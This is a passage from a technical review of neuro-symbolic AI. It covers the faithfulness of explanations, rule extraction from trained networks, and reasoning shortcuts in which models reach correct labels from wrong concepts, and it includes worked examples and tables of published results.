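Marra and colleagues treat this difference as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit. If a rule is used only in the training loss, users can't inspect it in the trained model. If the rule is still explicit during prediction, they can see how the predicted symbols relate to it and what each symbol contributed to the answer. They can also correct a symbol and use the correction to fine-tune the network so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

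They acknowledge that such an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic part and leaves out how the network produced its symbols. Every row of the table has this gap, so a penalty-trained network has no advantage over an explicit hybrid here, and it also lacks a symbolic part that a person could read.

### When no single trace explains the answer

Even an explicit symbolic part can be awkward to read. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that lead to an answer, so the answer may not match the likeliest reading of the images. Suppose that the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and that the network gives both images the same probabilities: 0.4 for 0, 0.3 for 1 and 0.3 for 2. The likeliest pair is "0 and 0", with a probability of 0.16. But the likeliest sum is 2, with a probability of 0.33, because three pairs contribute to it:

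| Pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

An explanation that showed only "0 and 2" would leave out almost two thirds of the reason for the answer. A complete explanation for two 15-digit numbers could involve about 10¹⁵ pairs. The user could still read the probabilities of the 30 digits, and in practice most of them would be close to 0 or 1. The problem is worst when the network is unsure, which is also when a user is most likely to want an explanation.

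If a penalty-trained network outputs two digits as well as their sum, the digits look like a trace of how it got the sum, but the network may compute the sum directly from the pixels. If a user corrected one of the digits, the sum wouldn't change.

### Constraints in the loss and constraints in the design

Whether a prediction depends on the concepts is something one can measure. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, divide interpretability into three requirements:

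- The model uses its concepts in the same way as the person reading them.
- The predictions depend only on those concepts.
- The relation between concepts and predictions is simple enough for that person to follow.

They wrote a formula for how badly a model violates each requirement, and compared three models on small artificial tasks. The first was a plain network. The second had the same structure, but its loss included the violation as a penalty. The third had extra layers that built the requirement into its design.

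Barbiero and colleagues tested the first requirement by checking whether models order examples as people do. If a person considers one object redder than another, the model should too. Each model learned scores for a set of examples, and the researchers measured both the average error and the share of pairs that the model put in the wrong order. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a person scores three objects 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90 for redness. Model scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.90 have a tiny average error but reverse the first two objects, while scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a large error but keep the order.

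The second test used inputs made of two numbers, and only four training examples. Its measure compares two gradients, one for the concept and one for the prediction. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect. With one concept and one prediction, the formula is:

violation = 1 − cos²(angle between the two gradients)

If the prediction changes only when the concept does, their gradients lie along the same line and the violation is 0. The violation is 0.5 when the gradients are 45 degrees apart and 1 when they are at a right angle, where a small change to the input can alter the prediction without altering the concept.

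For the third requirement, Barbiero and colleagues used data that followed a curve with some noise. They varied the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 10 and looked at how complicated a formula the network learned.

| Requirement | Plain network | Penalty in the loss | Built into the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts keep the person's order | Smallest average error, but most pairs reversed | Fewer pairs reversed | Fewest pairs reversed |
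| Predictions depend only on the concept | Gradients misaligned almost everywhere | Aligned near one point | Aligned everywhere |
| Simple relation | Free to learn a highly curved formula | Closer to the permitted form as the penalty's weight rises | Always in the permitted form |

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that requirements added to the loss hold only approximately and only on the training distribution, while requirements built into the model's design hold for all inputs. Konathala and colleagues found something similar for ordinary rules in their Warcraft experiments, where training with the rule layer helped little once the layer was removed.

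These tests illustrate the argument well but don't measure how large the difference would be in practice. In the gradient test, the penalty applied only at a single point, (0.7, 0.8). After about 1,000 passes through the data, the penalised network did about as well there as the built-in design. The effect unsurprisingly didn't spread to the rest of the input space, and applying the penalty at many points would have been a fairer comparison. The chain rule guarantees the built-in design's perfect gradient alignment, because that design computes its prediction from the concept alone. Barbiero and colleagues prove less about the order of the concepts than their conclusion suggests, because the proof covers only the pairs of examples used to build the model.

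The order test also involved no real person, since its scores were random numbers. It still shows that a low average error is poor evidence that a concept behaves as its reader expects.

### The same tests on larger models

People can read the reasoning that a language model writes out. Barbiero and colleagues applied their gradient measure to Qwen2.5, repeatedly asking it for a prediction and a step-by-step explanation. The violation was above 0.8 every time, so the prediction and the explanation responded to largely different features of the input. This supports earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful, but the evidence is indirect because the measure considers only small changes to the input. A more direct test would edit the explanation and check whether the answer changes.

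Steerling-8B is a language model with named concepts inside it, about 33,000 of which have human supervision. The violation fell below 0.1 when the calculation included only the 500 or so most active of these concepts, so by this measure they account for most of what drives each prediction. But 500 concepts for every word are too many for anyone to read. When the researchers switched off all but 16, the predictions depended only on those 16 but got worse.

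There is a general reason for this loss. A prediction made only from concepts can't contain more information about the right answer than the concepts do, and the concepts can't contain more than the original input:

information in the prediction ≤ information in the concepts ≤ information in the input

Barbiero and colleagues trained several small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts. A concept bottleneck model, which had to predict each word from the concepts alone, had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing at random among 20 words. Adding a residual, an extra channel for information that the concepts don't capture, removed most of the gap.

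The residual can undermine the explanation. Suppose a model recognises apples from two concepts, "round" and "size", and its residual captures texture. If texture is easier to learn from, the model may rely on it and stop improving its use of the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues prevent this by training the concept part on its own loss. The residual learns to correct that part's mistakes but can't change it, so a user can switch the residual off and be left with the readable model. They also encourage the full model to respond to concepts as the readable one does. If changing "round" to false lowers the readable model's score for "apple" by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by the same amount.

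This is a sensible compromise, but it makes interpretability a matter of degree. A user can read how much the concepts contributed to a score. If the residual contributed more, the concepts explain little of the decision.

Their test of redness in vision-language models shows another way readable output can mislead. They made copies of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and asked two models which of two copies was redder. Both models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. For one of them, Moondream2, the researchers then compared its internal representations of the images with those of examples sorted by redness. This recovered the correct order perfectly, so the network contained information that its written answers did not reflect.

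### Extracting rules from a trained network

Another approach is to train a network and then convert it into rules. The rules are useful as an explanation only if they behave like the network. Fidelity measures this as the share of inputs on which the two agree. High accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. In a yes-or-no task, if the network and the rules are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs.

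*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) describes a design in which converting the trained model into a logical formula doesn't change any answers. A user writes a formula with gaps and lists the candidates for each gap. For example, "[a, b] and [c, d]" means "either a or b, and either c or d, whichever fit the data better". Training gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, and the program combines the candidates for each gap as "(weight 1 and candidate 1) or (weight 2 and candidate 2)".

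For each gap, exactly one weight must be above 0.5, so the program subtracts the average of the two highest scores from every score, which leaves only the highest one positive. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. The sigmoid function then converts these to weights of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08, and rounding the weights selects the first candidate.

The guarantee comes from Gödel logic, where "and" and "or" both return one of their inputs unchanged, and "not" moves a value to the other side of 0.5. It therefore makes no difference whether one rounds the inputs or the final result. The other fuzzy logics lack this property, as the formula "A and B" shows when A is 0.6 and B is 0.7:

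| Logic | Value of "A and B" | Rounded result | Result if A and B are rounded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.6 | True | True |
| Product | 0.42 | False | True |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | False | True |

Bizzaro and Daniele tested this on 12 standard collections of tabular data. Their main comparison was with MLLP, a network based on product logic, and with the rules that one gets by rounding it. The table shows some of the F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

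| Data | MLLP as a network | Rules extracted from MLLP | Logic of Hypotheses, before and after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Letter recognition | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the bank marketing result, the extracted rules scored higher than the network, so they are the better choice for prediction. But the scores could differ only if the rules disagreed with the network on some inputs, so they are not a faithful explanation of the network's predictions.

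An ordinary neural network had the best average, at 0.89, about four points higher than the readable rules. Logic of Hypotheses scored higher than MLLP's extracted rules on five collections, the same on four and lower on three. Two of those three were chess and letter recognition, which have 18 and 26 classes. The guarantee also doesn't cover length, so a formula can match its network perfectly and still have too many conditions for a person to follow.

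The method can also use human-written rules. In one experiment, the system had to choose from fifteen candidate rules about wildfire risk, of which three were correct and twelve were plausible but wrong. One correct rule was that an area has fuel for a fire if it has forest, or if it has both dry vegetation and wind. The system learned faster from these candidates than a modified version of ∂ILP did. After training, a user can look up which rules it kept.

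### Rules on top of an image network

Images are harder because they don't come with symbols that rules can refer to. Bizzaro and Daniele turned noughts and crosses into a grid of nine handwritten digits, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square. The only label was whether X had won. An image network produced three outputs for each square, and a logic layer learned rules about those outputs.

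The best version of their system found the exact rule, which lists the eight winning lines, in four of 30 runs. DLN, another system that learns logic by gradient descent, performed well as a network but failed when the researchers converted it into definite rules. A user could not have predicted this failure from the network's accuracy alone.

The three outputs had no names during training. The researchers later found which digits each output responded to, and labelled the outputs X, O and blank accordingly. So although the formula is certainly faithful, its meaning depends on whether those labels are right.

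NeSyFOLD, which Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta introduced in 2023, starts with a trained image classifier. For every training image, it records whether each filter in the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to some visual pattern, is on or off. A rule-learning program then finds rules that predict the class from these on-off values. The system names each filter after the objects that appear in the image regions where the filter responds most strongly. A resulting rule might be "it is a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". When the system classifies an image, the rules replace the network's final layers.

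### Do extracted rules describe the computation?

Rules like these may summarise what a network does without describing how it does it. Suppose nearly every bathroom in the training images has both a bathtub and white tiles. The rule "a bathtub means a bathroom" could agree with the network on almost every test image even if the network responded only to the tiles. High fidelity on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that the network uses the bathtub. Testing that would require removing the bathtub from an image, leaving the tiles, and checking whether the network still predicts a bathroom.

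The objection applies most strongly to models that imitate a network. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik trained decision trees to reproduce a neural network's answers. Such a tree may agree with the network very closely, but it reaches its answers differently. Barbiero and colleagues cite research showing that other popular methods for explaining a network after training, such as maps of the pixels that mattered most, can be fragile and misleading.

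NeSyFOLD avoids part of the objection because its rules are what the system runs when it classifies an image. The rules describe this new system rather than the original network, and how well the two agree is a separate question. Logic of Hypotheses meets the objection best, because its formula contains the same operations as the trained logic layer, with only the weights and inputs changed from fractions to true or false. The objection still applies to the image network underneath both systems, since neither system explains why a particular filter or output responded.

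Mättas and colleagues recommend a way to check faithfulness that would meet most of the objection. It has four steps:

1. Decide exactly what counts as the explanation, such as a query, program or proof, and which symbolic program uses it.
2. Change an input, a concept or a fact in the database, and check that the explanation and the answer change together as the rules predict.
3. Check which stored facts supported the answer, and whether removing them changes it.
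4. Test whether the explanation helps people with a real task, such as finding errors.

The second step is the most informative for a hybrid. It would reveal the addition network that outputs digits without using them, because changing a digit would not change the sum.

### What two reviews found

Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, examined whether neuro-symbolic systems for language had delivered what their advocates promised. They narrowed 21,462 search results from three years of publications down to 59 studies, and recorded whether each study's authors reported meeting any of five goals: reasoning, interpretability, generalisation beyond the training data, learning from less data, and transfer to new domains.

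Only 20 of the 59 studies reported interpretability. Twelve studies met none of the five goals, and one, on a system that learned readable rules for playing text-based games, met all of them. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the field was "not there yet".

Studies that applied explicit rules or logic, during or after training, met 37.8% of the possible goals, compared with 29.4% for those whose knowledge was implicit in the network. In the explicit group, 48% mentioned interpretability, and the rest presumably could have claimed it but didn't. These results only weakly support the argument for keeping the symbolic part visible, since the studies also had different tasks and data, and many weren't trying to meet these goals.

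Hamilton and colleagues also write in their abstract that systems with logic compiled into the network satisfied the most goals. That is true of the total but not of the rate:

| Type of system | Studies | Share of possible goals met |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic program calls a network | 4 | 45% |
| Network and symbolic reasoner take turns | 9 | 40% |
| Logic compiled into the network or its loss | 23 | 29.5% |
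| Symbolic knowledge only prepares the network's input | 23 | 21.6% |

The two types that keep a separate reasoner have the highest rates, but four and nine studies are too few for a firm ranking. All the figures also rely on self-reports. Hamilton and colleagues counted the goal as met if a paper described its model as interpretable, whether or not anyone had tested that claim.

The coding by Mättas and colleagues deals with this weakness by separating measured benefits from claimed ones. Their tables draw on 152 papers. About half of the tags for understandability are "measured", and adding them up by type of system shows where that evidence is:

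| How the network and the symbolic part interact | Understandability tags | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| The network produces symbols for a program | 33 | 19 |
| A program runs or checks the network's output | 14 | 8 |
| A symbolic solver calls a network | 17 | 4 |
| Rules shape the network's training | 9 | 5 |
| Other arrangements | 10 | 5 |

Methods that use rules only to shape training have nine tags for understandability and 56 for performance, 50 of which are "measured". Researchers evidently use these methods to get better results and seldom study whether the trained network is easier to understand. That is probably reasonable, since such a network may have no symbolic part left to read. But it means the large body of evidence for rule penalties can't support a general claim that logical constraints make models interpretable.

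"Measured" is also a modest standard. A paper meets it by reporting a task, some data and a measure, which might be the number of rules or the accuracy of the predicted concepts. Meeting this standard doesn't show that the explanation was faithful or that a person understood it.

### Experiments with people

Neither review has a category for studies with human participants, so neither shows how common such studies are, but they seem to be rare. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb had already called for standard tests of comprehensibility in an earlier survey.

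Some experiments on hybrid systems involve people, but usually not to test whether an explanation helps them predict what a system will do or notice its mistakes. The coach who read AlphaGeometry's proofs was grading them, Dai and colleagues' forty volunteers were competing against the system, and Stein and colleagues' ten participants were judging whether texture was visible in photographs of leaves.

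The closest evidence comes from purely symbolic learning. In a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues, people couldn't work out the definition of a family-tree relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they saw the rules that a program had learned. In a later experiment with a simple game, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that people who received rules too complex for them did worse than people who had no help. Both experiments used rules about clean symbols, so they can't show how people cope when a network supplies the wrong symbols.

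Barbiero and colleagues argue that some questions about interpretability don't need human participants. Once someone has decided what a particular user requires, mathematics or a computer experiment can establish whether a model meets that requirement. They accept that the choice of requirements depends on people, and that a user study could refute the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. This division is useful, but it leaves the hardest part to the user study, because whether 16 concepts are few enough, or a formula short enough, depends on the reader.

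For a hybrid, the most useful experiment would test whether seeing the system's concepts and rules helps people catch its mistakes when some of the concepts are wrong. One group would see only the system's answers, and another would also see the concepts and rules. The second group might catch more of the mistakes, or a tidy chain of reasoning might make them less suspicious of a wrong answer.

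## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model fits the training labels as well as possible but its concepts differ from the true ones. Wrong concepts are hardest to notice in such cases because the final answer is right.

A half-trained digit reader doesn't meet this definition, because its mistakes lead to wrong sums and further training reduces them. A shortcut already minimizes the loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct it.

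Takemura and Inoue also distinguish reasoning shortcuts from trivial ways of satisfying a rule, such as never classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9. In a reasoning shortcut, the network satisfies the rules with different meanings. Marra and colleagues give an example that is close to both. If the only training signal for three images is that the first two digits must add up to the third, a network can satisfy it by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

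### Pedestrians labelled as red lights

The standard example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain pictures and the correct action, but no labels for the concepts. Either concept is a reason to stop, so the network can report "red light" in both cases:

| In the picture | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
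| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Both | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |

The last column shows what happens if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rule is right, but the ambulance drives at pedestrians because the network never reports any. Even testing the original car on all four kinds of picture wouldn't have revealed the problem.

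In their later overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if users only need accurate answers that follow the original rules. Shortcuts become a problem when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them as an explanation.

### Counting the readings that fit

The overview also gives a small example from MNIST addition. The training data contain only two kinds of example: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network reads each image separately. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit both labels. Only one is intended. In another, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

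The 2023 paper generalises this count. Let g be the true concepts in an example, such as (4, 5). A reading, α, turns them into predicted concepts, such as (3, 6), and β applies the rules to get a label, here 9. A reading fits if it leads to the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that pass this test, minus one for the intended reading:

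shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum runs over all the readings the network can learn, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. An image too blurred to read violates the first assumption, and a rule with a random outcome violates the second. The theorem also assumes that the designer chose the right list of concepts and that the model fits unlimited data as well as possible. It counts only readings that assign definite concepts. If two such readings fit, a probabilistic model may also be able to mix them in any proportion, which gives infinitely many more shortcuts.

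In the driving example, only the picture with neither a pedestrian nor a red light leads to "go", so the network has to read it correctly. The other three kinds of picture all lead to "stop", so the network can read each of them as any of the three. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, if the training data include every combination and the network is unrestricted, each label that fits M combinations multiplies the number of possible readings by M to the power of M. For MNIST addition, a network that looks at both images together has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings that fit the labels.

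Changing the training method doesn't remove these shortcuts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks treat uncertain concepts differently, but all three agree with ordinary logic when the concepts are certain. Marconato and colleagues use this to prove that the three methods share every shortcut in which the network is certain of its concepts.

### Four causes

The parts of the formula correspond to four causes: the rules, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

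Some rules make shortcuts impossible. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each either 0 or 1. If the label is 2A + B, each of the four combinations has a different label, so a network that gets every label right must also get the concepts right. If the label is "A or B", three combinations share a label, and the network can confuse them without getting a label wrong. Adding rules can reduce the ambiguity without removing it. In the example with 60, training on products as well as sums would still leave four readings, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. The overview incorrectly states that only the intended reading would remain.

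The coverage of the data matters more than its quantity. A million more pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9 would not rule out any of the 60 readings. Adding two 5s with the sum 10 forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and therefore a 4 as well, which leaves only the six readings of 3 and 2. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then leaves only the intended reading.

A network can still learn the wrong concepts when its training data include every combination of them. Suppose the concepts are three bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Each label fits four of the eight combinations, so a network that sees all three bits together can assign bit values to the eight possible inputs in 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways that give the right labels. By contrast, when a classifier relies on a watermark or a background, the cause is usually biased data.

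The ordinary training objective rewards only correct labels. An engineer can add a term that requires the network to reconstruct each image from its concept and some information about style. Two different digits then can't share a concept, because the concept wouldn't determine which one to draw. In the small addition example, this reduces the 60 readings to 36. The network can still swap 4 and 5, since it can learn to draw a 4 from the symbol "5".

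The architecture determines which readings the network can learn. If the same network reads each of the three bits separately, it can read them all correctly, flip them all, or read them all as 0 or all as 1. Only the correct reading gives the right label every time, because flipping three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With two bits, flipping both leaves the label unchanged, so one shortcut remains.

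Ordinary MNIST addition has no such shortcut if one network reads each image separately. The data include pairs of identical digits. Two 7s sum to 14, so the network has to read a 7 as 7, and the same argument works for every other digit. Concepts are harder to separate in a street scene, where the pedestrian and the traffic light appear in the same picture.

### Correct labels and wrong concepts in experiments

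The formula shows which shortcuts are possible, but not how often training finds them. To test this, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the three-bit task and on MNIST addition, with every combination in the training data. They kept only networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and checked how many had learned a shortcut:

| Method | Three bits, read together | Addition, images read together | Either task, read separately |
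|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The networks in the three-bit task received the bits themselves, not pictures of them, so poor image recognition can't explain the result.

Reading the images separately was not enough when the data left out most combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half of them with two even digits and half with two odd digits. Two smaller tasks used only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), with either the sum or the product as the label. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, with the score for labels first and the score for concepts second:

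| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

Simple algebra explains why the concept scores in the first row are almost zero. The sums of even digits in the training data are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Suppose the network reads a 6 as the digit t. To get the sums right, it must read a 0 as 6 − t, a 4 as 10 − t, an 8 as t + 2 and a 2 as 8 − t. These are all valid digits only if t is from 1 to 6, so six readings fit. Only t = 6 is correct, and any other value makes the network misread all five even digits. The odd digits also have six readings that fit, and all but the correct one misread every odd digit.

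In the product task, the labels determine only how the network reads a 0. It can swap 1 and 3, since their product is 3 either way. A 2 appears only next to a 0, so the product is 0 whichever digit the network reads the 2 as. The networks trained with the semantic loss or as Logic Tensor Networks never read the 2 correctly.

Some of these networks have label scores too low to meet the strict definition of a shortcut, which requires the best possible fit. Label scores stayed high throughout with the semantic loss, probably because that version had an extra neural layer between the concepts and the label. This layer can learn to produce the right label from badly chosen concepts.

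Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from real driving videos. The network predicts 21 concepts, such as "road clear", and the rules determine from them whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The training set had about 16,000 frames.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
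| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Without concept labels, the network was slightly better at choosing actions but much worse at recognising concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene. Shortcuts probably don't account for all its errors, since the concept score was only 60.5 even with concept labels. Some of those labels were also poor, because many frames in which the car could turn left weren't labelled with the concepts that would justify the turn.

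In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of adjustable tasks that includes MNIST-EvenOdd and BDD-OIA. They found that both neuro-symbolic and purely neural models often learned poor concepts, and described the problem as far from solved.

The suite also includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It writes the conditions on a reading as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the solutions. The program assumes that the network predicts each concept separately, so it doesn't count the additional shortcuts available to a network that mixes concepts.

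Shortcuts are common in benchmark tasks, but some of these tasks were designed to produce them. According to the overview, it is difficult to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

The overview describes a 2023 theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth about models that use one network to read every part of the input. They call a rule unambiguous if repeating a concept gives a different label for each concept. Addition passes this test because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. The odd-or-even rule for two bits fails, since "0, 0" and "1, 1" have the same label. When a rule passes, the theorem limits how many concepts can be wrong:

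concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of concepts in each example. To see where the root comes from, suppose a network misreads 10% of all 7s as 1s. Given two 7s, it misreads both about 1% of the time, and the rule guarantees that the label will then be wrong. Under some rules, a single misreading might not change the label, so the theorem can't assume that it will cause a label error. A label error of 1% therefore limits the concept error to a constant times 10% with two concepts, but only to a constant times 32% with four, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of concepts grows.

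The guarantee also depends on the training data. MNIST-EvenOdd uses addition and a shared digit reader, but none of its training examples contains two copies of the same digit, and the networks misread nearly every digit.

Samuele Bortolotti and others proved a more general theorem in 2025, which Marconato and colleagues restate in the overview. It applies when hedging between concepts that lead to different labels always makes the model less certain of the label, as it does in DeepProbLog. If there are no definite shortcuts, any such model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. This also rules out shortcuts that mix several readings, so only the definite ones need to be counted. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach a perfect fit. In one of Gao and Jiang's experiments with cats and birds, only the correct labels satisfied every count, but some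 training runs still ended with every label reversed.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, looked for a simple test of whether the rules and training labels allow only one reading. One obvious candidate is to check whether the constraints still hold after swapping two concepts. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can also be shortcuts when no swap works. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each symbol to be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also fit. Swapping two numbers never turns one of these readings into another, so the test misses both shortcuts.

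They also proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative reading is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and a computer can check it quickly. Nobody knows whether every task without shortcuts has a similarly short proof that it has none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as the weighted model counting in DeepProbLog. A solver can still settle many small cases.

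Most of Takemura and colleagues' analysis considers only readings that give each digit a different symbol, and this restriction can hide shortcuts. One example has five digits, 0 to 4, and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended reading is the only one that fits these sums and gives each digit a different symbol. But a network could also fit them by reading both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. One version of their checking program allows such readings, and it is the safer choice unless something in the training prevents two digits from sharing a symbol.

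### Valid explanations with the wrong words

When the car with the shortcut meets a pedestrian and stops, its explanation is that there is a red light and cars must stop at red lights, even though there is no red light in the picture. The decision is correct and the reasoning is valid. The explanation is also faithful to the symbolic part of the system, because the program did use "red light" to decide.

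The usual tests of faithfulness wouldn't detect this. If a researcher changed "red light" from true to false, the decision would change to "go", as the rule predicts.

Even a user who notices the mistake could make things worse by correcting only part of it. The network reported a red light and no pedestrian. If the user deletes the red light but doesn't add the pedestrian, nothing in the program's input requires a stop, so the car drives on.

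## Detecting, preventing and correcting wrong concepts

A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops, so its driving doesn't reveal the mistake. Engineers can look for such shortcuts in the rules and data before training, or in the concepts a trained network predicts.

### Checking the rules and data before training

In the method that Takemura and colleagues published in April 2026, an engineer specifies the rules, the training labels and the intended meaning of each symbol. A solver then searches for a different set of meanings that also fits the rules and labels. If there is none, the rules and data determine the concepts. Otherwise, the solver returns the alternative set, called a shortcut, in a form the engineer can read.

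The small addition task shows how this works. Its two training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5, and 60 readings of the four digits fit them. Adding a third example, a 2 and a 4 with the sum 6, reduces the 60 readings to six. If the network reads the 2 as d, it has to read the 3 as 5 − d, the 4 as 6 − d and the 5 as 3 + d, and these are all valid digits only when d is between 0 and 5. Labelling any one of the four digits determines d and leaves only the intended reading.

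Without the extra example, one label wouldn't be enough, because a label with ten possible values can distinguish at most ten readings. In general, if there are k shortcuts and each concept has r possible values, an engineer needs at least logᵣ(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Takemura and colleagues prove this lower bound for readings that give each digit a different symbol, and show that labelling every ambiguous symbol is always enough.

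They tested the method on eight tasks. When the solver found shortcuts, a second program removed them by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time, which is equivalent to adding a label. These are five of the results:

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two concepts share a symbol | Symbols fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (digits 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 |
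| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (real driving) | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Failed |

Each search took about half a second or less, although the solver stopped counting at 10,000. The repairs are less impressive than they look, because the program removed the shortcuts only by fixing every symbol in the BDD-OIA task (21) and the Kandinsky version (eight). The failure on SDD-OIA is puzzling, since fixing all 21 of its symbols should leave only the intended meanings.

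For the tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight invented examples instead of the real training data. The full data could rule out some of these shortcuts. The method assumes that the network always gives the same object the same symbol, whatever else is in the picture. Finding no shortcuts therefore doesn't rule them out for a network that processes several objects together.

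### Checking the concepts after training

The most direct test is to label the concepts in some images and compare the labels with the network's predictions. This takes few labels if errors are common. If a network misreads 10% of images, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. Rare concepts need their own samples, because 30 random street scenes might not include a pedestrian.

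A table of true against predicted concepts shows which ones the network confuses. Marconato and colleagues also describe concept collapse, the share of available symbols that the network never uses. A digit reader that uses only four of its ten symbols has a collapse of 0.6. But one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has a collapse of zero, so a low value doesn't show that the concepts are right.

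An engineer without any concept labels can train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks all fit the training labels but disagree about a concept, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concept is right, because training may produce the same shortcut every time.

### Adding rules, tasks and labels

An extra rule can sometimes separate two concepts. Suppose the car also has a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If the network recognises a green light in a scene with a pedestrian, it can no longer report the pedestrian as a red light. This only works if the training data include such scenes, and some tasks, such as addition, can't be given an extra rule without changing what they mean.

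Another option is multi-task training, in which the network must solve several tasks correctly using the same concepts. In the addition task, predicting products as well as sums leaves four of the 60 readings, and adding the extra example with the sum 6 leaves only the intended one. Marconato and colleagues point out that some second tasks help less. If the network had to predict whether the first digit was larger, instead of the product, 15 of the 60 readings would remain.

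Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Training on sums or products alone gave concept scores of at most 78.1 out of 100. Training on both raised the scores to between 98.3 and 99.8 for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

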